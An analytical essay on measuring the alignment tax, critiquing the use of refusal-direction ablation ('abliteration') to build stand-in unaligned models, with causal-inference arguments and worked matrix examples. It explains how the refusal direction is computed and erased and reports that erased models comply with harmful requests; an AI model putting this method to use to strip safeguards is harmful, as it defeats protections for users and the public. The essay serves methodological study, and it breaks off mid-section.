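# Why stripping safety training does not recover an unaligned counterfactual model

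## The alignment tax and the model it is measured against

The alignment tax is the capability or usefulness that an AI language model loses when its developer makes it safe. Measuring it requires comparing the released model with the one the same developer would have produced without the safety work. Anyone with access can test the released model, but the other model usually does not exist or exists only inside the company. Some researchers therefore remove the released model's refusals and use the result as a substitute for the missing model. Judging this substitute requires knowing which model is missing, and the literature contains at least four answers.

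### From predicting text to refusing requests

During pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of writing through a language model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but continues text and has no settled habit of answering requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked the base model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and it produced three more story assignments.

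Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked competing answers, and a separate reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model. This training changed the model's behaviour a great deal, although the imitation and reinforcement steps took only about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

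Developers have since extended post-training to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers start with an ordinary chat model and train it on long worked solutions, apply reinforcement learning in which a simple program checks the final answer, or do both. Some of a model's skill at mathematics and code therefore comes from post-training, so not all post-training is safety training.

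Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful outputs. It usually teaches refusals, which decline a request, often with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Safety data can be a modest share of the training data. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, describes a post-training mixture of 264,612 conversations containing 82.25 million tokens of assistant replies for the model to learn from. Safety sources supplied 10 per cent of those tokens, the same share as code.

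### Where the phrase came from

Wiktionary traces the phrase *alignment tax* to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The early sense was broad. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines the tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI, which would include money or development time. The narrower sense, a loss of test scores, came with the first experiments on large language models.

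Comparing the aligned and unaligned models was unusually easy for Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, because their intervention at that point was only a prompt, and deleting it restored the unaligned model. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They ran the same models with and without it. On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, hence their heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". On Lambada, a text-prediction test, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size.

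OpenAI also had both models when it compared InstructGPT with GPT-3. During reinforcement learning, scores fell on the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by mixing pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning step, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD.

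In that paper, however, "alignment" meant mainly doing what the user wanted. When labeling training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and they left training models to refuse for later work. The losses they reported came from training models to follow instructions, and safety training in the present sense contributed little.

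### Four candidates for the missing model

Written as a formula, the tax is a subtraction:

tax = Φ(M₀) − Φ(M₁)

Here Φ is the score on some benchmark, M₁ is the released model, and M₀ is the model without safety training. A positive result means safety training lowered the score, and a negative result means it raised the score. The main difficulty is deciding which model to use as M₀.

One choice is the base model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, a paper on a training method called orthogonal gradient projection, define the tax as the pretrained model's score minus the safety-trained model's score. Base models are at least sometimes available, which is the attraction. But the path from a base model to a released one also runs through instruction tuning, preference training and whatever reasoning training the developer adds. Let M_i be a model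 that has had all of this and no safety training. Then

Φ(M_base) − Φ(M₁) = [Φ(M_base) − Φ(M_i)] + [Φ(M_i) − Φ(M₁)]

Only the right-hand bracket concerns safety. The left-hand bracket is the effect of learning to follow instructions, with its sign reversed, and it can be far larger. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. If performance were measured by such preferences, the base-model definition would show a large negative tax even if safety training had done real damage. On French translation, the left-hand bracket has the opposite sign, so the definition would attribute to safety training a loss that instruction tuning had caused.

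Sun and colleagues do not use their own definition in their experiments. They take two models that have already had instruction tuning, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, train them further on 10,000 safety examples, and compare the results with the original Instruct models. With plain supervised training, the Qwen model's score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, fell from 64.33 to 57.30. Its score on the factual questions of SimpleQA fell from 3.33 to 0.79, and its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, stayed at 34.18. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the formula, but it measures the effect of additional safety training, because Qwen's developer had already safety-trained the Instruct model before release.

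Base models can also include safety work. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) applies safety interventions during pretraining and tests the resulting models for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If developers adopt this practice, subtracting the final model's score from the base model's will miss part of the effect of safety work but still include the full effect of instruction tuning.

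A helpful-only model, which its developer trains to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, is more closely related to the released model. Anthropic (2026) tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its development. Outsiders rarely get access to such models, though, and Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that developers typically build them as tools for adversarial testing, not as clean control groups, so outsiders can't be sure that they lack all safety training. A developer that wants a compliant test model may also change other parts of the training, and the measured difference between the two models would then include the effects of those changes.

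Comparing two releases with different safeguards does not measure the full alignment tax. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model, of which Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A difference in their scores would show only the effect of those additional safeguards, because the effect of any safety training they share cancels out.

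The remaining candidates come from rerunning the recipe, most simply without the safety data and with nothing else changed. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, includes this experiment for the supervised stage. Removing the safety data lowered the average safety score but left most skills roughly the same. This is good evidence that the tax is small for that recipe at that stage, but weak evidence about the tax at a company that uses more safety data or also rewards refusals in preference training and reinforcement learning.

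Dropping the safety data also leaves the model with less training data overall. With a mixture like the one in *Puro-2B*, it would lose 8.22 million tokens of practice at answering in the expected format. *Tulu 3* also reports that average performance kept rising as the supervised mixture grew, so the amount of data matters in itself. The alternative is to replace the safety data with an equal amount of other data. Yoon and colleagues did this by training two small models on the same 60,000 examples plus another 20,000, which were safety data for one model and ordinary instructions for the other.

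Replacement holds the amount of training constant, but it requires choosing what data to substitute. Let A be the shared data, S the safety data and O the ordinary data that replaces S. Dropping S gives a tax of Φ(A) − Φ(A+S), and replacing it gives Φ(A+O) − Φ(A+S). The two differ by Φ(A+O) − Φ(A), which is the value of the extra ordinary data and doesn't depend on S. If O consists of mathematics problems, the tax on a mathematics test will look large because it includes the benefit of the mathematics training that safety training displaced. An economist would call that an opportunity cost and might well include it in the total, but someone asking whether safety training damages what a model already knows would exclude it.

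With invented scores, and a released model that gets 70 on some benchmark, the four subtractions might come out like this:

| Missing model | Its score | Tax | What the difference contains besides safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58 | −12 | All other post-training |
| Helpful-only model | 73 | 3 | Any other change made to that version |
| Safety data dropped | 71 | 1 | The effect of a smaller training set |
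| Safety data replaced | 72 | 2 | Whatever the substitute data taught |

Each of the four results is a correct answer to a different question. People asking about a release usually want to know how the counterfactual model would have scored, meaning the model the same developer would have produced by following the same recipe without safety training. The dropped and replaced versions are two interpretations of that model. Which one is better depends on what the developer would have done with the time and data it saved, which an outsider can only guess.

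Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, complains that researchers had used the term loosely, as a difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment, and proposes a definition that needs no second model. It assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in its internal space. The tax rate is then

τ = ‖P_C v‖²

where v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the safety direction, C is the space that the capability directions span, and P_C v is the part of v that lies inside C. At τ = 0 the developer can push the model towards safety without touching any of the capabilities, and at τ = 1 every such push moves them. The attraction is that one could compute τ before any safety training takes place. But τ is a measure of overlap and not a number of points on a benchmark, and a test of its predictions would need scores from before and after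 safety training, which brings M₀ back.

### Two ways of stripping a released model

For most releases, an outsider cannot rerun the training recipe because the developer keeps the safety data private. If the developer has published the weights, an outsider can instead make a stripped model by working backwards from the finished one. There are two ways to do this.

Further training starts from the developer's finished model and uses examples in which the assistant complies with requests it would have refused. The model unlearns the refusals, and it also learns whatever else the examples contain. A weight edit calculates changes to the weights directly, without training on example answers. Some people who publish stripped models edit the weights first, then train the model to repair the damage from the edit.

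The best-known weight edit is refusal-direction ablation, which its users often call abliteration. It comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and averaged these lists over each set. Call the harmful average μ and the harmless average ν. The refusal direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

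r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

The edit then replaces weight matrices according to

W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W

W is a matrix whose output the model adds to the residual stream, and W′ is its edited version. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. The direction r is a column of numbers, rᵀ is the same numbers as a row, and their product rrᵀ is a square matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying along r. For any input z, the edited matrix gives

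W′z = Wz − r(rᵀWz)

The number rᵀWz is how far the original output extends along r, and the edit subtracts that amount along r. For example, if r is (1, 0) and the original matrix produces (3, 5), the edited matrix produces (0, 5). Once every matrix that writes to the residual stream has been edited this way, the model can no longer write anything along r.

Arditi and colleagues tested erasing and adding the direction in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. When they erased it, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added the unscaled difference μ − ν to the residual stream, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, claiming that yoga could be dangerous. So the direction controls refusal, and they report that erasing it had little effect on other capabilities. But both averages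 come from the released model, and the formula does not use the weights that the model had before safety training or would have had without it.

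## The case for a stripped model as the control

Defenders of the stripped model see it as an advantage that the edit starts from the released model alone. Yoon and colleagues, who make the fullest case for using one, wanted to measure how much worse safety training makes a model for users of different languages. Testing only the released model can't show this, because if it answers worse in Thai than in English, the cause may be its safety training or weaker Thai. They need a second model that doesn't refuse but has exactly the same ability in Thai.

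### Why they choose the edit

Supporters of using a stripped model as the control see problems with each alternative. A base model often fails to produce a coherent reply, so a comparison with it would mostly measure the ability to hold a conversation. A helpful-only model would be ideal if outsiders could get one and be sure it had no safety training. Training a fresh copy of a released model without safety data is expensive, and any other departure from the developer's private recipe would confound the comparison.

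That leaves refusal-direction ablation, which doesn't train the model on new answers. Yoon and colleagues reject the repair training that often follows it, because the measured difference would then depend partly on what the model learned from the repair data. They conclude that ablation alone gives the "most methodologically rigorous" stand-in for an unaligned model.

This is a reasonable argument for choosing the edit over further training, because it shows that the edit avoids a confound that training would introduce. But its proponents also assert that the edit leaves knowledge and instruction-following intact, which only measurement can support. The companies that sell stripped models make the same assertion more boldly. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* quotes the startup Abliteration as saying of its edited version of the Chinese model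 GLM-5.3, "Everything else is left alone".

Some evidence supports using a stripped model as the control. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation had little effect on other capabilities, and Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) mostly found the same in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail, and refusals disrupt this work. Ablation reduced Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate on such passages from 6.8 per cent to zero. The model's scores on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), HellaSwag and IFEval changed by at most a point, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points.

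Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether stripping changes behavior on a task unrelated to refusal. Two released models and their stripped versions, from the same publisher that Yoon and colleagues used, read identical briefings on 60 Warsaw stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. The released models made 10,800 predictions without one refusal. The stripped models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose clearly in Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the edit simply removes a restraint, such as pessimism caused by safety training. No model had any skill at predicting the market, so these are changes of inclination, and an ordinary capability test would probably miss them.

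### The study and its results

Yoon and colleagues compared four released models with stripped versions published by huihui-ai. They took 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, three collections of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. They used GPT-4o to translate the prompts from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. With the English originals, this made 1,800 comparisons for each pair of models.

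They chose such prompts because ordinary tests rarely trigger a model's refusals. Their quantity is therefore narrower than the alignment tax. It covers what users lose when the safety mechanism is active, but not losses such as knowledge the model forgot during safety training.

Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which of the two answers was more helpful. It saw each pair twice, in both orders, and gave a verdict on a five-point scale from "significantly better" for one answer to the same for the other. Its instructions told it to prefer the answer that gave more of what the user had asked for, and not to reward refusals. Safety Cost in a language L is then

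Cost_L = P(stripped answer preferred to released answer | L)

and the quantity they care about most is the difference from English, Cost_L − Cost_English. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the Safety Costs in per cent are:

| Model pair | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 44.1 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
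| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 36.9 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, without written-out reasoning | 57.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 | 44.1 | 43.8 | 45.0 |

The five other languages average 19.3 points above English for Gemma and 10.9 points above it for Qwen2.5. Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training has greater downsides for non-English users and often protects them less.

The other two pairs, Llama and Qwen3, don't show this, so the headline finding rests on Gemma and Qwen2.5. Llama's average difference is 0.6 points, perhaps only because the edit hardly worked on it. The stripped Llama gave unsafe answers to 30 per cent of harmful English requests, against 84 per cent for the stripped Gemma. Qwen3's difference runs the other way, at −10.3. Yoon and colleagues say this is because Qwen3's safety mechanism fails to engage outside English and so has few side effects. Their own safety figures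 make that hard to accept. The released Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.67 per cent of harmful requests in English, the same share in Thai, and only 3.49 per cent in Chinese.

### What counts as a draw

Whether a Safety Cost of 17.5 per cent is as modest as it looks depends on how the scoring treats ties. For example, the stripped model might win 20 of 100 comparisons, lose 20 and tie 60. If Safety Cost is how often the judge prefers the stripped answer, as the definition suggests, it would be 20 per cent, even though the models are equally good. If a tie counts as half a win, it would be 50 per cent.

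Yoon and colleagues report using the scoring system of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that ranks models by such comparisons. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper they cite for it, gives 10 points for a win, 5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and counts a significant win or loss three times. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, describes the same weights in a later version of Arena-Hard. The weights are symmetrical, so two equally good models score 50 per cent. Yoon and colleagues' reliability tables are consistent with this scoring, because they give the released model's win rate as one minus the Safety Cost, which would be wrong if ties counted for neither side.

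The 17.5 per cent figure means that the stripped Gemma lost heavily in English. It and the stripped Qwen2.5 lost on average in all six languages. The reliability tables, which leave out Qwen3, give the released models' win rates and show the same pattern. In one check, covering Chinese, Korean and Thai, the released models won 58.7 per cent. In another, which added English, they won 61.8 per cent with the usual judge and 63.1 per cent with the stronger GPT-5.2. In the English part of that check, they won about 68 per cent.

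An erratic judge is unlikely to explain margins of this size. When Yorke ran an unchanged Arena-Hard setup several times with GPT-4.1 as judge, about a fifth of the individual verdicts changed between runs but the overall score moved by only about a point. When native speakers and the judge used by Yoon and colleagues both picked a winner, they agreed 88 to 93 per cent of the time. The judge's instructions also penalised refusals, which favoured the stripped models.

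Gemma's results on OR-Bench-Hard show where the losses come from. In English, the released model refused 22 of the 100 prompts and the stripped model refused none, and the Safety Cost was 24.0 per cent. If the stripped model won every comparison in which the released model refused, only about two of those percentage points came from the other 78 prompts. The refusals look like a real loss from safety training, but when the released model did answer, the judge nearly always preferred its answer.

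This undercuts Yoon and colleagues' claim that safety training also lowers quality in answers that aren't refusals, mainly by making them less informative. Their evidence comes from a second judge, GPT-4.1, which labelled the reasons for each preference when both models had complied. It most often chose labels to do with useful detail and coverage. But those labels are reasons the winning answer was preferred, whichever model wrote it, so where the released model usually won, they are mostly reasons for preferring the safety-trained answer.

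If Safety Cost is read as the helpfulness lost to safety training, its level has the wrong sign for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Subtracting 50 from Gemma's English score gives −32.5, which would mean that safety training made the model far more helpful on the very prompts most likely to trigger needless refusals. Safety training may have improved the answers somewhat, or the edit may have made the stripped model's answers worse. Safety Cost can't separate these two effects.

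### Differences between languages

Yoon and colleagues rely on the differences between languages more than on the levels, and this is the better part of their case. Suppose, as a simplification, that the effects add up. Let t_L be what safety training costs in language L and d_L the damage from the edit, both in points of win rate. Then

Cost_L = 50 + t_L − d_L

Cost_L − Cost_English = (t_L − t_English) − (d_L − d_English)

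The last bracket is zero if the edit does equal damage in every language. The difference then measures how unequally safety training affects the languages, however large the damage is. But if the edit does the most damage in English, the formula yields a gap even when safety training affects every language equally.

They used P-MMEval, a set of ordinary multilingual tests, to check whether stripping damaged some languages more than others. For each language, they subtracted the drop in the English score from the drop in that language's score. The average absolute difference ranged from 0.56 points for Llama to 1.93 for Qwen2.5. These differences seem small compared with gaps of 10.9 and 19.3, and they conclude that stripping has no important language bias.

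Qwen2.5 lost 2.5 points on P-MMEval in English and less in every other language tested, with a 0.8-point gain in French. This pattern would inflate its gap. Gemma lost 2.5 points in English and between 3.0 and 4.8 elsewhere, which would make its gap too small. A more serious problem is that points on P-MMEval don't convert into points of win rate. Gemma, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 each lost about 2.5 points in English, but their Safety Costs there were 17.5, 28.4 and 57.4 per cent, so similar losses on these tests can accompany very different effects on the responses being judged.

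Answer length is visible to the judge. The stripped Gemma's English answers were typically 0.71 times as long as the released model's, while in the other languages the ratio lay between 0.94 and 1.07. This difference puts the stripped model at a disadvantage particularly in English. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, about two thirds of the total, the gap fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5, so most of it remained.

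They also cite *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), which found that erasing a direction computed from Chinese, German or Thai prompts made refusals collapse in the other safety-aligned languages too. If all languages share one direction, they reason, removing it should not affect any one language more than the others. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested the universality claim on Qwen2.5-14B with languages that have much less training data. The English direction still worked in Belarusian, where erasing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 24 to 99 per cent. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model hardly refused even before the edit, had no reliable effect in any language. That limits the universality claim but does little to weaken the argument of Yoon and colleagues,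 whose released models refused most harmful requests in all six languages. Their inference is weak for another reason, which is that a shared direction explains why refusals disappear in every language but does not show that the edit's other effects are equally strong in each.

Yoon and colleagues' best reply is a control with ordinary requests. They translated 300 prompts that should not engage the safety mechanism and repeated the comparison. If the edit had simply damaged English more, the gap should have persisted, but Qwen2.5's fell from 10.9 to −0.1 and Gemma's from 19.3 to 6.2. This is good evidence that most of the gap arises on prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful. However, about a third of Gemma's gap remains on prompts where safety training should play no part. The control is also reported only as differences from English, so it doesn't settle whether the stripped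 models do worse on ordinary prompts too. Nor can it rule out damage that appears only on borderline prompts, where the refusal direction is most active and erasing it has the largest effect.

The two small models they trained with and without safety data are a further check, because neither involves ablation. They acknowledge that removal may not isolate the safety components perfectly and may marginally affect other abilities, that full retraining with and without safety data would be a better experiment, and that the method works only on models with published weights. "Marginally" describes the P-MMEval scores better than Gemma's 17.5 per cent.

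### Scores that rise and scores that stay put

Other people who use stripped models look at the level of a single score, so equal damage across languages doesn't help them. Some also get the subtraction backwards. *The 2% That Keeps Your Model Polite*, a newsletter article, reports that a stripped Gemma 4 scored 2 per cent lower on MMLU and calls this the "entire measurable cost of safety alignment". But the stripped model stands in for the model without safety training, so its lower score implies a negative tax. A caption in Yoon and colleagues' appendix also attributes to safety alignment a drop that occurred in the stripped models.

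Once the sign is right, people draw two inferences of unequal strength. The first is that if a score rises after stripping, safety training had imposed a tax. This is sound if the edit can only lower scores, and the rise then understates the tax, because an undamaged model would have scored higher still. The inference is compelling when the released model refused a harmless question and the stripped model answers it correctly.

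But the assumption can fail. The stripped Qwen3's English answers were typically 1.26 times as long as the released model's, and a judge may reward the added material even if a model without safety training wouldn't have written it. *Ablating Safety* (2026), a paper on stripping models for computer-security work, uses a stricter standard, under which a higher security score counts as recovered usefulness only if the model's other abilities hold steady and a random edit doesn't produce the same gain.

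The other inference, that an unchanged score shows there was no tax, is much weaker. If safety training lowered the score by three points, and the edit recovered them but did three points of damage, the score would not change. It would also stay the same if the edit recovered nothing. There is no reason to expect that erasing a model's refusal direction will restore factual knowledge it lost during safety training, so its MMLU score could stay where safety training left it. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks seldom trigger refusals, so the edit has little to recover on them. The steady MMLU score that Wuhrmann and colleagues found is encouraging for a court that wants to use the stripped model, but it is compatible with a tax of any size in the knowledge that MMLU tests.

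## The case against: what the score difference contains

The same ambiguity affects a stripped model's score on every benchmark, because the alignment tax is the effect of one step in a model's training, while subtracting the released model's score from the stripped model's gives the effect of an edit made after training. The two numbers are sure to match if the edit exactly undoes the step, but an outsider who has only the released weights can't check whether it does.

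Yoon and colleagues accept that they "cannot literally reverse" the alignment of released models, and so the small models they trained themselves can't be used to measure how much performance the released ones lost through safety training. Ablation can be done without the developer's private training recipe, but it doesn't reverse the training.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians have a standard notation for questions of this kind. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a unit u, such as a pupil or a plot of land, that could receive either a treatment t or a control c. The unit has two potential outcomes, Y_t(u) under the treatment and Y_c(u) under the control, and the effect of the treatment is

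Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For the alignment tax, the unit is a developer's training run, t is the run with safety training, and c is the same run without it. Y_t is the released model's score and Y_c is the counterfactual model's score. The tax is Y_c − Y_t, which is the effect with its sign reversed.

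Researchers get around the problem with assumptions. One that Holland describes is that two units are so alike that either can stand in for the other. Training runs suit this assumption unusually well because a developer can start two runs from the same checkpoint. Another is causal transience, which means that an earlier treatment does not affect a later measurement. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off can reasonably claim to have seen both outcomes for the same room, but a pupil who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course can't then take the old one as if that year had not happened.

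Anyone who uses a stripped model as the control assumes causal transience, which here means that the edit removes the effects of safety training. In *Causal Inference*, a textbook mainly for health and social scientists, Hernán and Robins (2020) discuss a similar condition for trials in which each patient receives two treatments in turn. They call it the absence of a carryover effect and consider it implausible for the treatments their book covers. Safety training changes the weights, and the edit starts from those changed weights, so there is no obvious reason to expect transience here.

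It also matters how a model came to have no refusals. Hernán and Robins describe a man, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. The effect of "gaining 20 kilograms" therefore has no single value until someone specifies how he gains them. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* makes the same point about losing weight, which can result from exercise, cancer or amputation. Likewise, a model can lack refusals because its developer never taught them or because someone erased a direction from its weights, and the two models may answer the same chemistry question differently although neither refuses it.

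The alignment tax is by definition the effect of a particular intervention, the safety training. Some theorists argue that causal claims don't need a specified intervention, but this doesn't justify the shortcut, since the tax is defined by one. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* sets out a framework in which causal relations exist independently of anything people do, and manipulations are only a convenient way to investigate them. Under that framework, one can ask how refusing affects a model's score without saying how the refusals arose, but the answer wouldn't necessarily be the effect of safety training.

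Hernán and Robins's own discussion contains a better defence. If an employer sees only a photograph of a job applicant, the effect of obesity on the applicant's chance of an interview may not depend on how the applicant became obese. Similarly, how a model lost its refusals probably matters little if the outcome is only whether it refuses a harmless request. It matters more when the outcome is the quality of an answer or the knowledge behind it, which most benchmarks measure.

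The counterfactual model is reasonably well defined once someone has decided whether to drop the safety data or replace it, but even a well-defined treatment can be absent from the data. Hernán and Robins give the example of a researcher who wants to know the effect of heart transplants by surgeons with at least ten recent operations, when every surgeon in the records has done between five and nine. Tests on a released model and a stripped one have the same problem, since neither model is the counterfactual. Hernán and Robins call an effect identifiable if the data and the assumptions together are compatible with only one value of it. Here, identifying the effect depends almost entirely on the assumption that the edit undoes the training, and for ablation one can state exactly what that requires.

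### What ablation recovers in one weight matrix

Take a single matrix that writes to the residual stream. Let W be this matrix in the counterfactual model and D the change that safety training made, so that the released model contains W + D. Ablation turns this into (I − rrᵀ)(W + D), where r is the refusal direction as before. Multiplying out and subtracting W gives the error:

(I − rrᵀ)(W + D) − W = (I − rrᵀ)D − rrᵀW

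The term (I − rrᵀ)D is the residue, the part of safety training's change that writes in directions other than r. Ablation leaves it in place. The term rrᵀW is the damage, which is what the matrix would have written along r without safety training. Ablation deletes this too, because it removes everything along r.

The residue and the damage can't cancel in the matrix, because the damage lies entirely along r and the residue has no part along r. Ablation therefore recovers W only if both are zero. The residue is zero when safety training changed only what the matrix writes along r, so that D = rdᵀ for some row vector dᵀ. The damage is zero when W wrote nothing along r, so that rᵀW = 0.

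A small example has two numbers going in and two coming out. Let r = (1, 0), and write each matrix as its rows:

W = [[0.2, 0], [0, 1]]

D = [[0.8, 0], [0.1, 0]]

W + D = [[1, 0], [0.1, 1]]

Ablation sets the top row to zero and leaves the bottom row alone, so the stripped matrix is [[0, 0], [0.1, 1]]. Subtracting W from it gives [[−0.2, 0], [0.1, 0]]. The 0.1 is residue from safety training that ablation didn't remove, and the −0.2 is damage from ablation, which erased the 0.2 in W's top row.

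Suppose the first input number is large when a request mentions something dangerous. For the input (1, 0), the counterfactual matrix produces (0.2, 0), the released one (1, 0.1) and the stripped one (0, 0.1). The counterfactual model would have a little of whatever r represents, perhaps caution learned from ordinary text, while the stripped model has none. For the input (0, 1), all three matrices produce (0, 1), so a benchmark made up of inputs like that would find no difference between the models, however wrong the stripped matrix is on other inputs.

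The edit does bring this matrix closer to W. The squared entries of the error add up to 0.65 for the released matrix and 0.05 for the stripped one. In general, ablation reduces the error whenever ‖rᵀD‖ is greater than ‖rᵀW‖, that is, whenever safety training changed what the matrix writes along r by more than W originally wrote there. This condition is far easier to meet than the one for exact recovery, and it is plausible for a direction that so strongly controls refusal. But being closer in weights does not guarantee being closer in score, so the edit may not be enough even for someone who only wants a rough substitute.

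The example also shows why testing the two available models more thoroughly wouldn't settle the matter. Imagine a different history, in which the model without safety training would have had

W = [[0, 0], [0.1, 1]]

and safety training changed it by

D = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

The sum is the same as before, so the released and stripped matrices are too, but this time the stripped matrix equals W exactly. An outsider sees the same two matrices under both histories, so no test of them can distinguish the case in which ablation recovered the counterfactual from the case in which it missed it. This is what Hernán and Robins mean by a nonidentifiable effect. Testing the stripped model can reveal a good deal about the released one, such as information it contains but doesn't output. However, learning anything about the counterfactual also requires evidence about D.

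The evidence is mixed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found that safety training shifted a Llama model's internal activity along a dominant refusal direction and several smaller ones, which suggests that the residue isn't zero. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched five models for a set of directions in the weights that served only safety, and found none. By contrast, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that the change from safety training falls mostly in the left null space of the instruction-tuned matrix, the directions in which that matrix produces no output. If r lies there too, ablating it does little damage.

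But rᵀW would have to be zero in every matrix that ablation edits. Arditi and colleagues list each layer's attention and feed-forward output matrices, as well as the embedding matrix, which holds every token's starting vector. For the embedding matrix, this means that no token's starting vector, whether for "poison" or "the", would have any component along r in the counterfactual model. This is unlikely to be exactly true.

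### What the one-matrix case leaves out

A real model has dozens of layers, and each takes the output of earlier layers as input. Residue or damage in an early layer therefore changes the input to all the later layers, which may amplify the error or be unaffected by it. The layers also contain steps that are not matrix multiplications, so adding up the errors in the individual matrices doesn't give the error in the model's answers.

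D is the whole difference between two finished models, although the derivation also makes it look like something the developer added separately to W. If training in mathematics comes after safety training, it starts from different weights than it otherwise would have and adjusts them differently, and D includes that difference. When the developer mixes safety examples in with everything else, each update depends on all the earlier ones, so the safety examples influence the whole run. Some of D may therefore be a slightly different way of solving equations, and there is no reason for that change to lie along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

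In another respect, the condition is too strict, because models with different weights can perform equally well. For example, reordering the units inside a feed-forward layer changes its matrices but not its output. Violating the condition proves that the stripped model is not the counterfactual model, but does not show whether its score is wrong by a tenth of a point or by ten points.

### From weights to scores

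Let M_S be the stripped model, and as before let M₁ be the released model and M₀ the counterfactual one. The shortcut estimates the tax as Φ(M_S) − Φ(M₁). Adding and subtracting the missing score Φ(M₀) gives

Φ(M_S) − Φ(M₁) = [Φ(M₀) − Φ(M₁)] + [Φ(M_S) − Φ(M₀)]

The left bracket is the true tax and the right bracket is the error. Holland similarly distinguishes the true effect from the "prima facie causal effect", which is the observed difference between treated and untreated groups, and shows that the two generally differ.

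With pure ablation, residue and damage make up the whole error. Many stripped models have also had further training, and a tester usually has several published versions to choose from. The estimate then becomes

estimate = tax − residue − damage + new training + selection

Here residue is the points of tax that the removal fails to restore, and damage is the points that the removal itself takes away. New training is the points that the added data contributes, and selection is the points that the tester gains by picking a high-scoring version. That last gain is partly luck, because the highest of many scores probably benefited from chance.

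The following numbers are invented. Suppose the model would have scored 72 without safety training and scores 70 with it, so the true tax is 2. The errors enter one at a time:

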